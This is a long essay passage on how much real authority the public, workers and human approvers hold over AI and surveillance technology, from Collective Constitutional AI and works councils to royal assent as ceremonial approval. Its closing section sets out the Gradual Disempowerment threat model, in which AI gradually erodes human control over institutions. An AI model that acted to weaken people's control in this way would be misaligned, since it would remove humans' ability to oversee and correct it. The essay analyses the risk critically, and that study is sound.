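Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public wrote one. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on language and maths.

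The participants had a good deal of directive power, but the researchers set the terms. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting and removed duplicates and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. The voting revealed two groups with different opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. They kept the top statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with estimated agreement of 90% in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it.

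The formula protects minorities, because a statement that one group rejects scores badly however large the other group is. But the participants did not choose the formula or the cut-off, and they voted on separate statements, not on the finished constitution. Anthropic used the constitution to train a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the clauses in a model it released.

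OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design a democratic process for setting AI's rules and test it on at least 500 people. The company said the experiments were not, for now, "intended to be binding for decisions", and that developing better methods mattered more than the answers. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

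Two years later the company consulted the public itself. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had picked. Participants did not review the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. An AI model ranked the same answers according to that document, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

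Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The company acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as feedback mechanisms that help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". They may well improve the Model Spec, but participants do not control it if they can neither block changes nor require them. As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appeared to have given the public a binding vote on how its models behave.

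### Grading how much authority changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for arrangements like these, called Democracy Levels. For a given kind of decision, it measures how much authority a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly of people chosen by lot.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
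| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | The company, for any reason |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect by default | The company, by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision on the question it receives | Nobody, unless the decision proves infeasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for instance before every major release | As at level 3 |
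| 5 | Also decides when and how such decisions take place | Other bodies within the democratic system |

They rate Collective Constitutional AI as "arguably" level 1. The exercise could have reached level 2 if the criteria for editing and accepting the public's principles had been fixed in advance. At level 2, the public writes the decision and the company can veto it, which reverses the usual approval roles. Level 4 gives the public some control over the agenda, because the company can no longer avoid a vote by not calling one.

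A high level does not by itself make a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, operates at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent users. Facebook's old user votes might also look like level 4 on paper, because enough comments triggered them automatically. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether it can cope with low turnout and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result. Facebook's votes would have done badly on both of these criteria.

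### Works councils in Germany

German employees have a much stronger right. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have long interpreted this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule therefore covers much workplace software, including most AI tools that log what each employee does.

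If an employer goes ahead without the council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. If the employer and council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to an arbitration board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A labour court appoints the chair if the two sides cannot agree on one. The chair votes only to break a tie, and the board's ruling takes the place of an agreement.

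A refusal therefore delays a system and sends it to the board, which may still approve it. Suppose an employer wants software to assign all of a warehouse's shifts, the works council wants it to assign half, and both expect the board to settle on 65%. The council then has no reason to accept more than 65%, and the employer has no reason to accept less. With a plain veto, the result would depend on how badly the warehouse ran without the software, and a desperate council might have to accept 100%. The board protects the council from that pressure, but also prevents it from holding out for half.

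The employer pays for the council, the board and any necessary outside experts. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, although the council and employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee. This comes fairly close to the independent technical help that Arnstein wanted for citizens.

There appears to be no national count of how often works councils refuse a system or win changes, because most disputes end in private agreements. Court cases give some idea of how far the right extends. A German blood donation service let visitors post publicly on its Facebook page, and some complained about its staff. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the service could use the posts to monitor employees, so it needed the works council's agreement to offer the feature.

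In 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because the staff used private accounts in a web browser and the employer could not see what they did there. Since the council's power depends on monitoring, it may not cover an AI tool that changes people's work without recording it. An employer that decides to replace staff with software has to negotiate with the council, which can usually force the employer to pay compensation but cannot veto the decision.

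Even where the right applies, it concerns how an employer uses a system more than how the vendor built it. A works council can insist that managers never see individual scores, but it will rarely get a vendor to retrain a model. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) describes the same limit in journalism, where staff may comment on a tool's interface but have little influence over its training data or objectives.

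Workers without approval rights over AI may have to strike for them. Hollywood's writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and the contract that ended the strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI.

### Police surveillance in American cities

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Police surveillance meets all three conditions. For example, residents can't opt out of a camera on their own street.

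Since 2016, roughly two dozen American cities and counties have passed laws that require elected officials to approve police surveillance technology, many of them after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The laws cover AI tools such as face recognition and automated licence plate readers, as well as simpler equipment. Typically, the police must publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy for its use before the council holds a public vote. If the council refuses, the police may not buy or use the technology, except in cases such as emergencies.

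The police usually write the report, and the laws generally provide no money for independent experts. Some cities have advisory boards of residents, who are typically unpaid. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine members and reviews each proposal before the council does. Campaign groups such as the ACLU supply much of the remaining expertise at their own expense.

Councils seem to approve most police requests, but some have banned whole technologies. San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Oakland banned predictive policing software in 2021 with the support of its commission. In 2023, San Diego's council approved a plan for about 500 streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, although the city's advisory board had opposed it.

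A council's refusal holds only if the police cannot get the technology another way. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban two years later, allowing searches for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that a private non-profit had been scanning faces with its own cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The council had not approved the arrangement, but the police did not own the system.

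Voters can also choose to weaken a check on surveillance, as they did in San Francisco, whereas in Philadelphia officials took this power from the public behind its back. San Francisco's police used to need approval from the city's Board of Supervisors before they could use a new surveillance technology. In March 2024 voters passed a measure that lets the police use most new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. They can generally continue after that unless the board votes to stop them.

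### Where these rights fall on the ladder

| Who is affected | What they can refuse | What happens then | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| People an AI company consults | Only to take part | The company decides | 4, consultation |
| Residents on a surveillance advisory board | To endorse the technology | The council can approve it anyway | 5, placation |
| Residents, through their elected council | The technology, if a majority of the council agrees | The police may not use it | Depends on whether they can win a majority |
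| German employees, through a works council | Technology that can monitor them | An arbitration board decides | 6, partnership |

Works councils satisfy most of Arnstein's conditions for partnership. Employees elect them, the employer pays for their time, and neither side can change the ground rules because parliament wrote them. But fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a council. Those that do are mostly large, so councils still represent roughly two-fifths of private-sector employees. Councils also do not answer to everyone an AI system affects. Job applicants, for instance, cannot vote in a company's council elections, although a hiring tool affects them more than any current employee.

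City councils are harder to place on the ladder, because the rest of the city can outvote a heavily policed district, as happened to Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York. For the district's residents, the public hearing may amount to consultation, even though the city's voters as a whole have real control.

### Whether public approval is too slow or too unskilled

Critics of public approval often say that it delays useful technology. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but need not be, and that better methods would help. Their argument is about what is possible, and approval rights have a more mixed record in practice. San Diego found that its law applied to hundreds of tools the city already used. Unpaid volunteers were unlikely to review that many carefully in a short time, and the city had to extend the deadline.

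But San Diego adopted the law because skipping approval had gone badly and had probably taken more time than asking first would have. The city had installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras in a project it promoted mainly as a way to save energy. Residents protested when they learned that the police were using the footage, and in 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras switched off.

Elected bodies can also act fast when a question is simple. In November 2022, acting under a separate state law on military equipment, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that allowed police to use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. In Germany, employers and works councils often sign framework agreements with standard terms for new software, so they do not have to negotiate each product from the beginning. There is no good measure of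 how long the remaining disputes delay AI systems.

The evidence that ordinary people lack the skill is weaker. The public constitution did not make Anthropic's model worse at language or maths, and the people who designed WeBuildAI's algorithm seem to have improved on the staff's decisions. Neither case settles the matter, because Anthropic's researchers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and both groups were choosing values, which is easier for a layperson than spotting a technical fault. To judge whether a plate reader misidentifies cars, a council needs an expert, and who pays for that expert matters more than the members' own education.

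Some questions may also be too fine-grained for a public vote. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports an experiment in which Montréal residents compared pictures of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, one of them tuned to local people's preferences. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani argues that planners should record such indifference instead of forcing a choice. The indifference is also a reason to ask citizens to approve a system's purpose and limits, and to leave individual outputs to people whose job is to check them.

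Even then, approval takes work. Sorrentino and colleagues interviewed ten staff members at a European newsroom, who wanted influence over AI but did not want participation to add unpaid work to their jobs. German law gives works council members paid time to participate, while American cities mostly expect residents to do so in their evenings.

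## Ceremonial approval and what it is worth

German works councils and American residents' boards depend on laws that people campaigned for, but the British monarch's right to refuse bills is older and goes unused. A bill needs royal assent to become an Act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* dates the last refusal to 1708 and describes assent today as a formality. That year, Queen Anne rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland, and even then she was following her ministers' advice.

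Approval is ceremonial, a kind of dignified tokenism, when the rules require it and everyone treats the approver with respect, but she never refuses in practice. Officials inform her and thank her, but they don't have to plan for a refusal. She may be diligent and well informed. A monarch would sign a bill even after studying every clause, whereas a programmer who clicks through permission prompts could start reading them and reject one.

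### The dignified and the efficient

The word "dignified" comes from the journalist Walter Bagehot, who in *The English Constitution* (1867) divided the parts of old constitutions into two kinds. The dignified parts "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and the efficient parts do the governing. In his opening chapter, *The Cabinet*, the Queen heads the dignified parts and the prime minister heads the efficient ones. Bagehot thought a government needed both, because it has to win people's loyalty before it can use that loyalty to govern.

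His explanation was condescending. He believed that most people were too uneducated to respect a government for being useful and needed some theatre. But even if he was wrong about that, a respected figure may win trust for a process she does not run.

Bagehot held that the monarch no longer had a veto, and would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. She kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He thought a wise king would want no others. Over a long reign, such a king would outlast many ministers, and could remind each new one how a similar policy had failed before.

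These are an adviser's rights, so Arnstein would presumably class them as placation. Bagehot also doubted that most monarchs would use them well, since a king keeps his palace and income whether or not he reads his papers. Some of the paperwork was pointless anyway. For much of her reign Victoria signed every army officer's commission, and the backlog ran to thousands, so some men received theirs years after leaving the army. Her signature is unlikely to have kept out any bad officers.

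Two European monarchs have refused to give ceremonial approval to a law. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium, a devout Catholic, told his prime minister that he could not sign a law allowing abortion. The government declared him unable to reign and signed the law in his place, and parliament restored his powers the next day. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law on euthanasia. Parliament then changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

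Both men refused and neither stopped anything. One can therefore test a veto by asking whether a proposal's supporters would respond to a rejection by changing the proposal, in which case the veto is real, or by finding a way around the approver, in which case it is ceremonial. Philadelphia's Area Wide Council had a real veto in 1967, when the city needed its support to win a grant, and at best a ceremonial one by the summer of 1969.

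### Changes made before the signature

Unlike the more familiar royal assent, King's consent (Queen's consent until 2022) suggests that the monarch has some influence on legislation. Parliament needs this consent before it can finish passing a bill that affects the Crown's powers or the monarch's property and personal interests. The requirement goes back to at least 1728. It is only a parliamentary rule, as Thomas Adams points out in Verfassungsblog's *Consent to Govern* (2021), and the courts would not strike down a law passed without it.

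Parliament's officials, not the monarch, decide which bills need the monarch's consent, according to *King's and Prince's Consent*, a guide by the government lawyers at the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel. UK Parliament's *The process*, part of a 2014 committee report, describes what happens next. The government department sends the Palace the draft bill with a letter explaining the bill and its effect on the Crown. It also sends a copy to the royal family's solicitors, and the royal household gets at least 14 days to consider it. By convention the monarch follows ministers' advice, and a request for consent counts as advice to grant it. Ministers who wanted the monarch to refuse would not ask, so the monarch hardly ever refuses.

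The same committee found no evidence that the process had ever altered legislation. In February 2021, however, the journalists David Pegg and Rob Evans published government papers from the 1970s that showed otherwise. In 1973 the government was preparing a bill that would reveal who owned shares in listed companies. The Queen's solicitor told officials that disclosing her holdings would be embarrassing, and the government added an exemption for heads of state and governments, which covered her. Verfassungsblog lists other cases of lobbying, over land leases, road safety and historic monuments.

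Buckingham Palace replied that any claim that the sovereign had blocked legislation was "simply incorrect" (Inverness Courier, *Queen did not block legislation, says Buckingham Palace*). That is probably true, but it does not address what the papers show. The Queen did not need to block a bill that officials had already changed to suit her. Like the presidents whose vetoes Congress anticipates, she could approve every bill and still influence its contents.

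An article in The Conversation describes an arrangement that keeps refusals out of the record. Ministers in Australia and New Zealand gave the Queen "informal" advice first, and formal advice only after she had accepted the informal version. She could therefore truthfully say that she had never rejected formal advice. In 1986 she objected to a plan for Australia's state premiers to advise her directly, and her private secretary worried about "outlandish advice". She consented only after long negotiations changed the wording, so a log that began with the final text would have recorded only her approval.

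### What an ordinary approver lacks

The Queen saw the companies bill before the public did, when the government could still change it by redrafting a few lines, without embarrassment. Her solicitor knew which clause would hurt her and could explain this privately to the people drafting the bill. She also had extraordinary standing. The Conversation reports that officials looked for ways to accommodate her before asking their ministers.

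It is less clear how much the consent procedure itself contributed. The Queen also met the prime minister every week, with no record of what they said, and large companies get bills changed without any formal right to approve them. But the procedure ensured that the draft reached her solicitors in time, which a company cannot count on.

Nevada's referee has almost none of these advantages. She sees a ruling only after the tool has written it, and she probably has no private way to reach the engineers who could change how the tool weighs testimony. If she complained, few officials would hurry to satisfy her. But she can refuse a draft without causing a constitutional crisis, and her department is supposed to correct the drafts she refuses.

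An institution could fairly easily show its approvers proposals early. Nevada's department, for instance, could show referees each planned change to the tool's instructions and ask for comments before adopting it. Private access is a worse practice to copy. The Queen used her private access to protect her own finances, and the public found out 48 years later. An approver who bargains in secret may have real power, but the people affected cannot tell whether she uses it for them.

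Nobody outside government can say how royal consent works today, because the recent records are closed. But the procedure is still common. The Guardian's *Queen's secret influence on Scottish law revealed* counts at least 67 Scottish bills that the Queen vetted, although the Palace and the government call the process "purely formal". In July 2026 the Green MP Siân Berry introduced a bill to bring the royal household under freedom of information law. UK Parliament's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (Amendment) Bill* (2026) lists it as awaiting its second reading, but bills that individual members propose without government backing seldom become law.

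### Reasons to keep the role

People who need approval for a proposal usually have to explain it. In 1850 Queen Victoria complained that her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, sent dispatches without her agreement. She required him to state clearly what he proposed, not to change it once she had approved it, and to send her drafts in time to read them. An institution could set almost the same three requirements for AI decisions that need human approval.

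But Victoria also warned that she might dismiss a minister who disobeyed, and Palmerston lost his post the following year after another dispute over acting without consultation. Having to give reasons disciplines a proposer most when bad reasons have consequences. Software can write a fluent justification for any draft within seconds, and a ceremonial approver has no way to impose consequences for a poor one. The justification may still help somebody else, such as a claimant who appeals or an auditor who compares a thousand rulings, but only if the institution keeps the reasons and lets other people read them.

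A second argument is that an unused right remains available for an emergency, though whether that is reassuring depends on who holds the right. In 1975 Australia's governor-general, John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, while the Senate was blocking his budget. No Australian governor-general had dismissed a prime minister before, but the dismissal took effect. Australians still argue over whether Kerr should have used the power, partly because an unelected official removed an elected one.

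A right can also be lost through disuse. In 1856 Victoria tried to create a lord whose title would not pass to his heirs. The House of Lords refused to seat him, arguing, according to Bagehot, that the Crown had lost this power by not using it. People who approve AI decisions may lose the skill to decide cases themselves before they lose the right to do so. A referee who has signed AI drafts for ten years may no longer be able to write a ruling from the evidence, and one hired after the AI arrived may never have learned. An institution that wants a usable reserve power would need to have its approvers decide some cases without the AI.

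The remaining argument is that asking for people's approval shows them respect. Psychologists have tested a version of this argument. They use "voice" to mean a chance to express a view on a decision that someone else will make.

### Being heard without being heeded

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley asked students to do a scheduling task for which an experimenter set a production goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal. Others were invited to comment only after he had told them it was fixed, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

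The students' sense of control explained only part of the difference. People evidently value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it is a sign that the person in charge takes them seriously. This supports Tritter and McCallum's point, against Arnstein, that participation can be a goal in itself. It also shows why placation works. An experimenter who did not intend to change the goal could make the procedure seem fairer by asking for comments.

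People may not need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having an opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If approvers react the same way, an agency could improve their opinion of the process by adding a "reject" button, even if none of them ever pressed it.

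Robert Folger (1977), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, found that this effect has limits. Participants worked for pay that another person divided unfairly over several rounds. Some could tell that person what they thought of the division. Pay gradually improved for some participants and stayed low for others. Having a say made people more satisfied when their pay improved. When it stayed low, having a say did not help and could leave them more resentful than people who had no say. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

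Later research mostly found that fair treatment makes bad news easier to accept. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed many studies and concluded that procedure and outcome have to be considered together, and that a fair procedure makes the most difference when people dislike the outcome. That seems to contradict Folger, but the situations differ. Someone who loses once after a courteous hearing can believe that the decision was close, while repeated weekly objections that change nothing give a person evidence that nobody is listening.

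These experiments measured how fair people thought a procedure was, mostly in short tasks with little at stake, so they cannot show that it was fair. Courtesy without influence works best on people who have not been there long enough to notice that they have no influence, so short consultations and frequently replaced panels deserve suspicion. An approver who has grown cynical may understand her position better than a contented one, as the New Haven residents apparently did when they demanded to know why they had not helped write the proposal.

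### Lending approval and taking blame

A ceremonial approver also affects people who never meet her. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks readers to imagine two hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatment, one that applies the plans automatically and one where doctors review them. Most people would probably prefer the second. The article cites a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They assume the human will catch errors, consider individual circumstances, explain the decision or listen to an objection.

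These are all sensible things to want, but the doctor's signature does not guarantee any of them. If she cannot explain the system's plan or has no authority to change it, patients trust the hospital more without being any safer. Much of this research asks people to react to imagined cases, so it may exaggerate how much real patients care. Even so, the signature is a good modern example of what Bagehot thought the monarchy did for the cabinet. He called royalty a "disguise" that let the country's real rulers change without most people noticing, and he approved of it. Green worries about much the same effect, that human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

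When an AI decision goes wrong, the person who nominally approved it may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

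One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots misjudged what the aircraft was doing. Many commentators blamed them. Elish argues that automation had also left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at an especially bad moment.

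People who oversee automated systems sometimes deserve some of the blame when those systems fail. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she could have braked, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always drove safely, which people do badly.

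A ceremonial approver of AI decisions may be worse off than a British monarch, because ministers take responsibility for what the monarch signs. Bagehot imagines a wise king addressing his minister, and the king begins by reminding him that the responsibility for the policy is the minister's. Under this convention, the monarch lost the power to refuse but was also freed from blame. Nevada's referee has no such protection if her name is on a ruling that the tool got wrong. An institution that does not expect its approvers to refuse could at least follow the same convention and hold the people who chose and configured the system responsible for its decisions.

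### When nobody needs the approver

Approval can become ceremonial without anyone planning it, even when the approver pays full attention. In In-Mind's example, the hospital's system is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the system will be right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 8%. So when only one of them is right, it is the system about 69% of the time. If the system improves to 99%, that figure rises to 96%. A conscientious doctor who knows these numbers should nearly always defer to the system. Her best policy is to sign unless she can tell which cases she can judge better than the system, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could when they had heard the caller.

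Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what might happen if this occurred across a whole society. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well because people can steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions have needed people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and those wages have helped pay for the consumer spending that makes up about 70% of the economy.

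If AI does most of the work, fewer people are needed, and Kulveit and colleagues think this also weakens people's deliberate control. Strikers have no leverage over an employer that can run without them, and a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections and signatures could still continue, much as royal assent continued after Parliament had taken over the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the eventual loss of influence could be permanent and might even end in human extinction, but they do not estimate how likely this process is.

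Kulveit and colleagues also predict that companies with strict human oversight will lose out to those that give AI systems more control. Human review is already the slow part of some processes. Nevada officials estimate that the referee's review takes 67% to 86% of the time needed for a ruling with the tool, so a department that wants to save more time will have to cut the time she spends on review. Claude Code's permission prompts were slower than the classifier that replaced most of them and, according to the company's evidence, less accurate, though this is only one company's product.

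A good reply to the argument from competition is that a rule binding every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. Regulators require two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, so no airline loses business to a rival that flies with one. Governments could require human approval of AI decisions in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to change the rules, and that states face competition too. Their answer seems stronger for military and industrial uses than for benefit appeals, because an agency such as Nevada's unemployment office has no foreign competitor.

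The claim that people keep their rights only while institutions need their work is also doubtful. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments are afraid to offend them. Norway has earned enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. These cases suggest that well-established rights can survive a decline in economic need, but they do not show what would happen if institutions stopped needing people altogether. Kulveit and colleagues say of this dependence on people that "we have never seen its absence." Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders.

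Ceremonial approval may well become more common if two pressures continue. Competition gives institutions a reason to cut the time their approvers spend, and the public's preference for human involvement gives them a reason to keep a visible approver. A hospital whose patients like to see a doctor's name on their treatment plan will want her signature, but it may not want to pay for the half hour she would need to check the plan.
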